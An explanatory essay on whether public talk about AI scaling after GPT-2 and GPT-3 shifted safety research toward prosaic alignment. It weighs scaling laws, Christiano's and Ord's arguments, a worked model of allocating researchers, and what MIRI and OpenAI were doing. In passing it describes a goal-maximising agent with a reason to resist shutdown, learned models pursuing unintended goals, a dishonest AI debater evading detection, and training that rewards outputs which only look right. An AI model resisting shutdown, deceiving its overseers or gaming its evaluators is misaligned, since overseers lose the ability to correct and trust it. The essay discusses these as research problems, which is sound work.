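# Did talking openly about AI scaling turn safety research toward prosaic alignment?

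## What are the scaling hypothesis and prosaic alignment?

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks become generally intelligent when they are large enough and trained on enough data with enough computing power. Prosaic alignment is research on getting general AI to do what people want, assuming its builders use current machine-learning methods and no new ideas about the nature of intelligence. The two became linked between 2019 and 2021, when OpenAI released the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and some writers who worried about AI risk said publicly that larger models of the same kind might be enough for general AI. One reason for saying so was the hope that the safety field (the researchers, organisations and funders who work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI) would move time and money from other safety work to prosaic alignment.

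### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Given a stretch of text, a language model of this type assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It calculates these probabilities through a very long series of multiplications and additions that use adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are random too. During training, a program feeds in real text, checks how much probability the model gave to the actual next token, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. It repeats this over billions of tokens. Nobody labels the text or specifies what it is for.

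Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in training a model. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate it at roughly six operations per parameter for every token of training text. They measure it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations a second. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

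OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI at first withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. GPT-2 could also do several other tasks to some extent. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) got it to summarise news articles by adding "TL;DR:" at the end, though the summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. Their explanation for these abilities was that the web is full of tasks somebody has already done, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation, and a good enough predictor of web text has to learn some of them.

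GPT-3 followed in May 2020. It kept almost all of GPT-2's design but was more than a hundred times larger (Brown, Mann et al., 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*).

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2019 | May 2020 |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | 40 GB | 570 GB |
| Reading comprehension (CoQA, F1 score), no examples in the prompt | 55 | 81.5 |
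| Factual questions right (Natural Questions), examples in the prompt | 4.1% | 29.9% |

The last row involves few-shot learning, the ability that drew most attention. Until then, the usual way to make a language model good at a particular task was fine-tuning, a further round of training on thousands of labelled examples. In few-shot learning, the user instead writes some worked examples into the prompt, typically ten to a hundred, followed by an unsolved case. The model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. On Natural Questions, the examples raised GPT-3's score from 14.6% to 29.9%. The gain was larger on an artificial puzzle in which the model had to recover a word with random punctuation or spaces inserted between its letters. It scored about 8% without examples and 67% with a hundred. Few people write such puzzles on the web, so the model was probably working the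 task out from the prompt. Brown and colleagues left open whether, in general, the model learns something new from the examples or recognises a task it saw in training.

Radford and colleagues had also put examples in the prompt when they tested GPT-2 on these questions, but the method didn't start to work until 2020. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a discussion in which participants found it remarkable that these abilities came merely from a larger model and more data.

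### What the scaling law predicts

Researchers measure a language model's prediction error with the loss. To calculate it, they average the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token in a test text. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.30, and a model that is always certain and right has a loss of zero. These figures are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The same loss is 1.44 times as large in bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms.

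A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data or training compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained a wide range of models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss fell smoothly as any of the three grew, provided the other two weren't limiting the model. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They concluded that most of a growing compute budget should go to larger models and relatively little to more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development of models as large as GPT-3 to that advice.

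For the GPT-3 family the law is

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where L is the loss and C the training compute in petaflop/s-days. At GPT-3's 3,640 the formula gives 1.73. At a thousand times more compute it gives about 1.24. The exponent is small, so progress along the curve is expensive: ten times the compute takes about 10% off the loss, and halving it would take nearly two million times the compute.

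GPT-3 was a fair test of this curve, since it extended the earlier trend by two orders of magnitude of compute and landed close to the line. But nobody has derived the law from first principles, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models, because different experimental conditions produce different slopes. The curve also has to flatten somewhere, because no predictor can always know what a person will write next, so some loss will always remain. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) estimated this minimum loss for images and video but could not get a meaningful estimate for language, even with data from the largest models.

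In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an influential 2020 reading of these numbers, the essayist Gwern Branwen mixed two units in claiming that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The GPT-2 figure is in bits. It is the base-2 logarithm of ten, because GPT-2 did about as well on its own test text as a model choosing evenly among ten tokens. The GPT-3 figure is in nats, as Henighan and colleagues confirm by listing the same law with its unit. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.30, and the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for model size also gives 2.30 for 1.5 billion parameters. So the loss fell by about a quarter, though the two models were tested on different texts. On the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text on which OpenAI scored both models, the published results imply a fall of only about a sixth.

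The correction strengthens Gwern's case for expecting gains from more compute. He asked what a further 30% fall might bring, if a 50% fall had already brought so much. In the corrected units, a thousandfold increase in compute should bring a step about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

The loss doesn't show which abilities a model will have, because it is an average over every token and most tokens are easy. Gwern estimated that a model with a perfect grasp of "he" and "she" would beat one that guessed between them by less than 0.02 bits per character. A model can therefore gain an ability that matters a great deal to people while its loss barely changes. Arithmetic is the standard example. The GPT-3 family's loss fell smoothly with size, yet the version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions and subtractions right only about half the time, while the full model got every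 two-digit addition right. Henighan and colleagues found something similar when they asked models of increasing size for the first and second presidents of the United States. Tiny models gave no sensible answer, mid-sized ones favoured George Washington for both, and only the larger ones got both right, although the loss on the correct answer improved smoothly throughout. Other abilities, such as reversing the letters of a word, didn't appear in any GPT-3 model.

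Gwern wrote in his essay that he didn't know what a model with a loss of 1.24 could do, and that he knew of nobody who did.

### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the further premise needed to argue from a falling loss to general intelligence. *The Scaling Hypothesis* distinguishes a strong version from a weak one. On the strong version, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. On the weak version, scale is necessary, but researchers must also find the right algorithms, roughly one for each thing a mammal's brain does, and each will need a great deal of compute. Gwern attributed the strong view to OpenAI and the weak one to its rival DeepMind. This was an outsider's interpretation of how the two companies behaved,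 and neither had endorsed it.

The case for the strong version rests on what a model must learn to predict text well. A model can lower its loss at first by learning which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words tend to occur together. The errors that remain after that are of a different kind, such as a character who dies and is alive again ten sentences later, or ice cream that melts in the freezer. To remove the last of these errors, a model would need something like an understanding of what the text is about. A model that predicted text as well as a person in every situation would be hard to tell from a person in writing.

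That shows what a low enough loss would mean, but it doesn't show that anyone can reach one. Gwern lists ways scaling might have failed: the world might not contain enough text, the compute required might have been impossibly large, or the architecture might have stopped improving while its performance was still poor. He took GPT-3 as evidence that none of this had happened yet. Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, were more guarded. They thought scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits" and would need help from other methods, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a numerical reward) and adding images. Whether they held the weak version of the hypothesis depends on what counts as a new algorithm. The methods they named already existed in 2020, and a believer in the strong version could accept them all with little change to that view.

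### Prosaic alignment and agent foundations

Safety researchers commonly call an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano considered the possibility of "prosaic" general AI, a system that could replicate human behaviour and that people could build without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is the attempt to align such a system. Christiano thought this work should have priority, partly because it could begin at once.

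When prosaic alignment was proposed in 2016, reinforcement learning was doing well at games and seemed the most likely route to general AI, and GPT-2 was more than two years away. Prosaic alignment assumes only that general AI will come from methods broadly like the ones researchers already have, so it doesn't depend on language models or on the strong scaling hypothesis.

One such problem is how to specify the reward. Reinforcement learning needs a number that a computer can calculate. A computer can calculate a company's profit, but not what its owners would really want done in their name. One solution is to show people pairs of outputs, train a second network to predict which of the two they will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Brown and colleagues named learning an objective from humans as a promising direction for models like GPT-3. But the method is only as good as the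 people's judgement. Someone who compares two long computer programs may choose the one that looks right, and training then pushes the model towards programs that look right, whether or not they are. How to give a useful training signal on work that people cannot check themselves is an open question in prosaic alignment, and researchers can run experiments on it with the models they have.

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on how an ideal agent reasons, decides and keeps its goals, largely independent of how anyone builds AI. It is most closely associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* introduces the difficulty of giving an agent a safe goal with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom scores 1 if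 the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and always maximises its expected score. It can never be certain that the cauldron is full, so one more bucket always seems slightly worthwhile. It also has a reason to stop Mickey from switching it off, since it couldn't then top up the cauldron.

The research problem is to write down a goal that would make an agent do its job and let people shut it down, without trying to cause the shutdown itself. An answer would be a definition or a theorem. The approach is attractive because an answer would apply to any machine, including a neural network, but people may not learn much about a particular trained network from a proof about an ideal agent.

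Three more terms often come up in arguments over which of these deserves the effort. Timelines are estimates of when general AI or transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. An information hazard is a true piece of information whose spread can cause harm. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who held that the one secret about the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it could be built. The counterfactual effect of an act, such as publishing an essay, is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

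## What was the argument for speaking openly, and when does it work?

The argument for talking publicly about scaling has five premises:

1. Language models may reach general capability if developers keep making them larger.
2. The safety field has divided up its work on other assumptions about how and when general AI will arrive.
3. Safety researchers and their funders change their plans in response to public argument.
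4. Work fitted to the systems that are actually coming is worth more than work that isn't.
5. The extra push that public argument gives to AI companies is small.

If all five hold, a writer who thinks scaling may work should say so. Redirection (a shift of researchers' time or funders' money from other safety work to prosaic alignment) will then reduce the risk more than faster progress increases it. The writer only needs to think scaling has a moderate chance of working, provided the field is acting as if the chance were much lower.

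Andy Jones came close to this argument in July 2020, in the comments under his post *Are we in an AI overhang?* on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk. The post argued that large technology companies could already afford models a hundred times bigger than GPT-3. Jones added in the comments that much safety work seemed likely to "help make a hypothetical kind of AI safe" and not the prosaic kinds that companies were building. Another LessWrong writer, orthonormal, called for more support for prosaic projects the same month. The argument fails if Jones was wrong about the field, because researchers who already work on prosaic alignment can't be redirected to it.

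### Why prosaic work would deserve priority

In his 2016 case for prosaic alignment, Christiano argued that if companies built general AI with current methods, nobody would know how to align it, and building it would not teach them how. Since prosaic AI takes no new insight into intelligence, its builders would learn only which designs and training methods work best, and they would have a real system to experiment on. Christiano thought this might make alignment research several times more efficient, but he did not think it would take researchers from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem. People who plan to wait until such AI exists before working on alignment are therefore counting on an insight that building it would not provide.

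Christiano also argued that there is a limit to how much a missing detail can matter. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on which of several designs wins, and the most likely one has a one-in-four chance. Researchers can already work on that design, so knowing the winner in advance would speed up their work by at most a factor of four. He thought the details most likely to matter were large architectural choices, and the number of those is limited.

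He also guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later, because less work will have gone into the problem by then and returns diminish as more is done. AI is also most likely to be prosaic if it arrives early. So although he said only that the chance of prosaic general AI was above 10%, he thought prosaic AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

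The philosopher Toby Ord had argued for something close to the opposite in a 2014 essay on when to work against existential risks, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. People see distant threats poorly, so research on a specific danger decades ahead may address the wrong danger, a part of it that mainstream researchers would have dealt with anyway, or a problem that later tools will make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that such research is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He recommended spending the early years on training, building up the movement and "course setting", his term for finding out whether the whole effort is heading in the right direction.

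These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Ord was writing when the median expert in one survey gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, and his discount shrinks as human-level AI gets closer. Evidence that scaling works therefore strengthens the case for prosaic work, because it suggests that prosaic AI is both more likely and closer. Redirecting research is also a kind of course setting, which Ord considered more valuable the earlier it happens.

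A commenter on Jones's post imagined an early commitment to this approach, in which a tiny safety organisation founded around 2010 worked only on aligning scaled-up versions of that year's best AI. Most of its results would have led nowhere, but it might have attracted talent and money that it could later have moved into deep learning. Or it might have become a laughing stock by 2015 and discredited the field. Fitting safety work to current systems helps only if they are the right systems to study, and the systems of 2010 were not.

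### How much could redirection be worth?

An example with invented numbers helps here. Suppose the field has 100 researchers, and a share x of them does prosaic work. Let p be the chance that general AI, when it comes, is prosaic. If it is prosaic, only the prosaic work helps. If it isn't, only the other work does. Both kinds have diminishing returns, and the natural logarithm is a convenient way to represent them. The expected value of the field's work is then

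p·ln(1 + 100x) + (1 − p)·ln(1 + 100(1 − x))

which is highest at x = 1.02p − 0.01. Someone who puts p at 0.2 should want about 19 people on prosaic work (x = 0.19), and someone who puts it at 0.5 should want 50. Unless p is close to zero or one, the best plan is a mixture. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, reaches a similar view about dates: nobody should be sure when transformative AI will arrive, and that uncertainty should shape the field's whole portfolio of work.

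Suppose the field has divided itself as if p were 0.2, but a well-informed estimate would be 0.5. The prosaic side has so few people that moving one person there adds four times as much as the other side loses. Moving 31 people, enough to make the two sides equal, is worth about as much as making the whole field 25% larger without changing the split.

The gain also has an equivalent in time. Let the value depend on the total work done before general AI arrives, and let that be ten years away. The evenly split field would match the badly split field's ten-year result in just under eight years. So public argument could hasten AI by up to about 24 months before the lost working time cancelled the gain. Smaller moves offset less, but not in proportion:

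| Researchers moved to prosaic work | Share on prosaic work afterwards | Hastening of AI that the move would offset |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 6 months |
| 10 | 0.29 | 15 months |
| 20 | 0.39 | 22 months |
| 31 | 0.50 | 24 months |
| 61 | 0.80 | under 1 month |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few people who move, so a public argument can be worthwhile without converting the field. An argument that converts too many people is nearly worthless, because once 61 people have moved, the field is as lopsided as it was before, but in the other direction.

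Whether speaking openly helps also depends on whose estimate of p is right. If the field's estimate of 0.2 was correct and the writers persuaded it to adopt 0.5, the same 31 moves would do as much damage as losing 18 of the 100 researchers.

The least realistic assumption is that work of one kind is useless if the other kind of AI arrives. Christiano thought prosaic alignment would help with whatever AI people end up building, because any such system will probably use many of the same techniques. Supporters of agent foundations can say as much for their theorems about ideal agents. Letting work count at half its value in the "wrong" case, and keeping everything else the same, changes the result of the 31 moves a great deal:

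| Which work keeps half its value in the other case | Effect of moving 31 researchers, in months of the field's work |
|---|---|
| Neither | gain of 24 |
| Both | gain of 2 to 3 |
| Only prosaic work | gain of 37 |
| Only the other work | loss of 14 |

Two people who agree completely about scaling can still disagree about whether redirecting safety research is good, because they disagree about how well each kind of research carries over, and scaling laws have no bearing on that.

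The 24-month figure also depends on steady staffing, with every year of the decade contributing the same amount of work. If the field grew by 20% a year instead, more of the work would fall in the last years, which hastening removes, and the figure would shrink to about 12 months.

Some research also has to happen in sequence. Ord compares it to a skyscraper, where nobody can build a storey before the one beneath it. If alignment needs ten years of consecutive steps, dividing researchers better can't make up for two missing years. But if hardly anyone has begun the prosaic sequence, starting it early is worth more than one would estimate by counting researchers. Ord was less certain about this effect than about any other he discussed.

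The example also leaves out companies. If a public argument brings another company into a race, it may do more harm than shortening the time available, because developers in a close race have a reason to skimp on safety. The example treats researchers as interchangeable too, but a gifted mathematician may be a mediocre experimenter, and three exceptional people may matter more than thirty average ones.

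A person can also want the larger prosaic share without changing their mind about p. If work counts four times as much in the prosaic case because that case comes sooner, the best split at p = 0.2 is already half and half. Four is well below the tenfold difference Christiano guessed for early arrival. Readers who accepted his reasoning in 2016 didn't need GPT-3 to persuade them, so the news about scaling would have given them less reason to shift toward prosaic work than it gave others.

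### Why believers might not switch

Redirecting safety research requires people to change their work as well as their views. A commenter under Jones's post answered his complaint about hypothetical AI with four reasons a researcher might reasonably stay with other work: prosaic safety may be hopeless, retraining takes a lot of effort, researchers disagree about how likely prosaic AI is, and there may be few clear projects to join.

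Evidence about scaling can directly settle only one of these disagreements, the one about probability. A public argument can help by laying out that evidence for people who haven't followed it, but it can also mislead them. Jones had written that GPT-3 would set off projects a hundred times larger, with timelines "measured in months". Nine months later he called his own post "shrill" and said that reality had substantially undershot his fears. A researcher who had changed careers because of that forecast would have overreacted, even if prosaic AI was the right thing to prepare for.

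A researcher who thinks prosaic safety is hopeless has no reason to switch to it, however high p is. Work makes a difference only in futures where success is possible, so such a researcher would plan for futures in which general AI takes a long time, even while thinking them unlikely. Christiano knew that some researchers at MIRI held roughly this view. They thought that aligning an AI safely would take a much deeper understanding of intelligence, and that people who built one without it would be in serious trouble. He replied that nobody can be confident a problem has no solution, because that is a claim about every approach anyone might ever try. He added that if the problem is insoluble, it is extremely important to establish that, since the world would then have to rely on coordination to avoid building such systems. The underlying disagreement, according to the summary of his views in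 AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, is that he expects AI resembling current systems to be easier to align than MIRI does. GPT-3 did little to resolve this, because it was evidence that companies could build more capable models but didn't show whether anyone could control them.

The worked example can also account for retraining. The commenter suggested, as an illustration, that someone who changes direction might work at 0.6 of their previous productivity for an extended period. With that penalty, nobody in the example should leave other work for prosaic work until p passes about 0.29. A writer could therefore raise estimates of p across the whole field from 0.2 to 0.25 without causing anyone to switch. At p = 0.5, about 24 people should still switch, down from 31 without the penalty.

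Research on academic careers suggests that changing fields is hard even for young people. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a penalty for changing discipline as early as doctoral admissions, before applicants have much expertise or reputation to lose. Those who changed and enrolled were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, though the evidence is only suggestive. These are university disciplines with formal gatekeepers, and a small field with no settled curriculum may be easier to enter. Still, the finding complicates the hope that public argument might work mainly on newcomers. They have no earlier safety research to abandon, but many would have to leave another field. If the result about recommendations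 carries over, personal contact with people already doing prosaic work would help them more than further public argument.

Ready projects were scarce in 2020, as Christiano's own account implies. He said that the problem was nearly as tractable before prosaic AI existed as it would be afterwards, but also that researchers would need some good ideas before they knew which experiments to run. An independent researcher can start from there, but someone looking for a job needs a more defined project. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, published in March 2021, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, described one possible kind of project, which was to take existing models that could outperform people at some task and try to align them. She wrote that her institution was "very uncertain" whether to prioritise such work and wasn't seeking grant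 applications on it. So nine months after GPT-3, even a researcher who was convinced about scaling would have found no grant programme behind this proposal.

An argument that only raises p is therefore a weak way to get established researchers to move. It would work better if it came with projects, salaries and an answer to the objection that the work is hopeless. Orthonormal did at least ask for support for particular kinds of work, in addition to making a forecast. But the argument may not need to move many people. In the example, if only three in a hundred overcome all four obstacles, their move still makes up for half a year.

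### How large is the push to AI companies?

Under Jones's post, Gwern wrote a long comment on why Google and DeepMind weren't already training much larger models. Another commenter doubted that it was good for the comment to get a lot of attention. This commenter wrote that OpenAI cared more about the public good than a typical AI group, and that Gwern had in effect written a persuasive essay on why other groups should compete with OpenAI.

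Jones's figures show why this was a serious worry. He put the computing cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million, with perhaps another $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so a lack of money was clearly not holding them back. Gwern had argued that OpenAI's competitors could copy its approach fairly easily and lacked only "the courage of their convictions". If he was right, a persuasive essay could give them the conviction they lacked.

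Jones answered that executives hardly needed an essay to wonder why a competitor had something they lacked, and that OpenAI had itself shown them the evidence by letting outside developers use GPT-3. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because an idea that occurs to people easily can still need a lot of repetition before a large company spends a billion dollars on it. As another commenter pointed out, carmakers could have concluded at any time in the previous 15 years that electric cars were the future, yet most were slow to act. Gwern expected the rivals to be too set in their views to change course until it was too late, in which case the essays would be harmless but also unpersuasive.

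Christiano gave the fullest defence of openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), which discusses sharing test results and descriptions of what existing models can do. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing this information are five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress. He argued that people who build language models already know their abilities well, so publication mostly informs everyone else. Those who want to scale as fast as possible are already running short of chips, money and trained scientists, so more enthusiasm speeds them up less and less. He also doubted that many ideas depend on one person to publicise them. For example, within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered that the model does better if it writes out its reasoning step by step.

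He also argued that speeding up AI now is partly offset by slower progress later, because early spending uses up easy improvements that companies would otherwise have made later. For investment in language-model agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps), he guessed that each day of speedup now leads to about half a day of slowdown later, though he was open to anything from none to nine tenths of a day. He also thought a day later on was worth perhaps twice as much as a day now, because researchers will have more dangerous and more realistic systems to study. On those numbers, the time gained later is worth roughly as much as the time lost now. In the worked example, a push that at first brought AI a year closer would bring it only six months closer in the end, which moving three researchers would roughly make up for.

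These arguments fit 2023 better than 2020. By 2023 companies were spending billions on larger language models, so one more enthusiast made little difference. In 2020 far fewer enthusiasts had large budgets, so adding one may still have mattered a lot. Christiano's point that early investment slows later progress does apply to 2020, perhaps more strongly, since more of the easy improvements were still available. It is therefore uncertain how much open discussion sped up progress, but the effect per reader was probably larger in 2020 than Christiano's ratio implies.

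Jones's later experience suggests it was still small. In the spring of 2021 he wrote that convincing the people with large budgets had proved much harder than he expected, and that he was "not unhappy about this". In the same comment he said he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety, even among people he would have expected to respond as he had. Both observations come from one person's circle, but they show a difficulty with the argument, which requires essays to persuade safety researchers without persuading executives. If essays persuade neither group, publishing them does little harm but also little good.

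There is some reason to expect the two to differ, because the essays had a particular readership. The moderator who chose Jones's post for wider circulation on LessWrong had worried that it might be an information hazard, but decided that it added little risk. He thought that many people in machine learning already held the view, and that the post gave more attention to safety than its successors probably would. Promoting it would mainly send it to readers who cared about safety. It had already spread on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, so holding it back would mostly have kept it from the people it was meant to help.

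### Would telling people privately have been enough?

The obvious alternative to speaking openly was to tell only safety researchers and their funders. OpenAI had already published GPT-3's results, so only the interpretation could stay private, but that was the part that might have encouraged a competitor. The safety field was small enough that letters and meetings could have reached most of its decision-makers.

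Private persuasion does well in the worked example, where ten moves secure 15 of the possible 24 months and a few dozen good conversations might produce ten moves. A conversation can also address several of the reasons for not switching better than an essay can. A funder can offer a salary in private, and a senior researcher can suggest a project or write a recommendation. Anyone who thinks the push to AI companies was large should find this option attractive, because it keeps much of the benefit and avoids most of the harm. The argument could still have leaked, because some safety researchers worked at the companies in question and a secret that changes what dozens of people work on is hard to keep.

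Private messages can't easily produce common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, give the example of residents who each watch an act of vandalism through a crack in the curtains. All of them know what happened, but none knows that the others know, so they can't count on one another to act.

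In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), Steven Pinker and colleagues measured how common knowledge affects coordination. Participants imagined that they were bakers who could make dinner rolls for a small profit or hot dog buns for a larger one. The buns would pay only if the butcher made hot dogs, which he would do only if the price was high. According to *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, an Association for Psychological Science report on a talk by Pinker, about 10% chose the buns when a messenger had told only them the price. Just under half did when the butcher had heard it too but neither could be sure what the other knew, and about 90% did when a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

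The founder of a prosaic research group in 2020 needed a funder who would pay for the work, colleagues who would join and reviewers who would take the results seriously, and each of them had reason to wait for the others. Private letters could have convinced them all but left them waiting, because none would have known that the others were convinced. The LessWrong moderator had this in mind when he wrote that a good public summary might create common knowledge and help people coordinate. A researcher with a secure salary and freedom to choose a topic, however, could switch topics based on private knowledge alone. In the worked example, such a person does even better by switching when few others do, because the neglected topic has higher returns. Public knowledge still helps there, because seeing how many others have switched makes it less likely that too many will.

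Embarrassment may also keep people from acting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had made this argument about general AI using a 1968 experiment. Students alone in a room filling with smoke responded 75% of the time, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored it. He thought a fire alarm works mainly by making it common knowledge that leaving is socially safe, and that no event would do the same for general AI. Katja Grace (2021) doubts that alarms work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, an alarm was also ringing, and the person among the actors still didn't leave. She thinks groups usually act on a danger gradually, as evidence builds and a few people risk looking foolish by speaking early. If Grace is right, an essay on scaling could do some good without creating common knowledge, by making the next person less embarrassed to agree.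 Private letters do less of this because nobody sees who has agreed.

However, common knowledge can exist among just the people in one room, if they hear the same thing together. A closed meeting of the main funders and research leaders could have settled who would pay for prosaic work and who would do it, with less risk than a public post of persuading a rival company. For coordinating people who already knew each other, a meeting would probably have been the better choice.

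It could not have drawn on criticism from strangers, such as the readers who publicly questioned Jones's forecast and got him to revise it. It also could not have reached anyone its organisers hadn't heard of. Jones first recorded his anxiety about AI in his diary on 3 June 2020, next to a link to Gwern's May newsletter, and nobody drawing up an invitation list that spring would have had a reason to include him.

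## Was the safety field really focused on agent foundations and long timelines?

The second premise of the argument for speaking openly is that the safety field had planned its work on other assumptions about how and when general AI would arrive. Andy Jones said something like this in July 2020, but he was new to the field. The premise can be checked against what the main groups were doing in 2019 and 2020, especially MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind.

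### MIRI

MIRI fits Jones's complaint best. It published its agent foundations agenda in 2014, and in *2018 Update*, its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), wrote that the agenda's problems were still a major focus. Much of the work concerned embedded agency. MIRI wanted a mathematical description of how an agent could reason well when it is part of the world, is much smaller than the world, and has to reason about itself. Textbook models instead put the agent outside its environment, receiving inputs and sending back actions.

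In 2017 MIRI added a second programme to look for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" to replace gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training. Its researchers wrote software to test their ideas. Soares did not expect the results to handle tasks such as classifying cat pictures any time soon. He wanted an optimiser that people could understand and direct from the start, even if it was slower than modern machine learning. Prosaic alignment takes present methods as given, so this programme was about as far from it as agent foundations was.

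MIRI also decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private by default. Soares gave several reasons, including the time it takes to explain half-formed ideas, but the main worry was that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more capable AI. He thought publishing something like interval arithmetic would be safe, because it limits the error in a calculation without making computers faster. Probability theory was his example of the risk, because it cannot classify a picture by itself but people later built machine learning on it. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of result a new insight would be. Researchers had also reported thinking more freely when everyone in the room knew that nothing would be shared outside it.

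This policy makes MIRI's research hard to measure, because outsiders could see only a small and possibly unrepresentative part of it. MIRI was also large by the field's standards. It expected to have 20 research staff by February 2020, after roughly doubling its team in two years, and estimated its 2019 spending at around $6 million (MIRI, 2019).

Some of it did involve machine learning. MIRI had announced an agenda on the subject in 2016, and people outside sometimes took this as a hedge in case AI turned out to be prosaic. Larks, who reviews the field's output every year for donors, had thought the move a mistake, but in *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* concluded that it had changed MIRI's direction less than the announcement suggested. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said he didn't think any of its major programmes had been focused on prosaic alignment, including this one. He distinguished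 three ideas that are easy to run together:

- people can align a general AI built with current methods, without new insights into intelligence;
- general AI may descend from current methods;
- working with machine learning can improve people's understanding of alignment.

According to Bensinger, the 2016 agenda assumed some combination of the last two, but not the first. Most of MIRI's researchers then chose not to pursue it because they didn't find its problems tractable enough.

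Bensinger's distinction weakens the premise even for MIRI. In November 2018, three months before GPT-2, Soares worried that people might reach general AI through huge amounts of gradient descent, much as evolution had produced human minds without any model of what it was doing. He objected that such a system would be too opaque to align, even if its robustness improved greatly. MIRI's leaders therefore disagreed with prosaic researchers mainly about whether prosaic alignment could succeed, and an essay on scaling couldn't settle that.

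MIRI did employ at least one person whose public work was prosaic. Evan Hubinger joined in 2019, the year he and his co-authors published *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The paper considers whether a trained network might itself search for ways to reach a goal, and whether that goal might differ from the one its developers trained it on. Hubinger then studied this problem in amplification, Christiano's proposal in which people supervise an AI on hard questions by breaking them into easier ones. In 2020 he compared 11 leading proposals for building safe advanced AI with current methods.

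In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. This was partly because progress seemed too slow, given when they thought general AI might arrive. He wasn't sure whether they had carried out the programme badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong.

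MIRI's failed programme was its search for an alternative to gradient descent. MIRI continued its agent foundations work on embedded agency, and picked two such projects as its most interesting public research of the year. It didn't mention GPT-3 in the statement or announce a move to prosaic work. Its leaders were still pessimistic about most proposals they had seen, and expected their next projects to look unlike what was popular elsewhere.

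### The other four groups

Christiano, the leading advocate of prosaic alignment, was working at OpenAI by 2018, and the safety team's research followed the lines he had set out. The team's main method was to learn a reward from human judgements. In September 2019, eight months before GPT-3, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues used people's choices between outputs to fine-tune GPT-2. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarisation model in the same way, using comparisons by paid contractors. On average, its summaries of Reddit posts and newspaper articles were better than the ones people had written.

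The team also worked on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person who knows less than either picks a winner. The team hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth. Beth Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often avoid being caught by using words ambiguously. They added a form of cross-examination, which makes it harder for a debater to change position during an argument.

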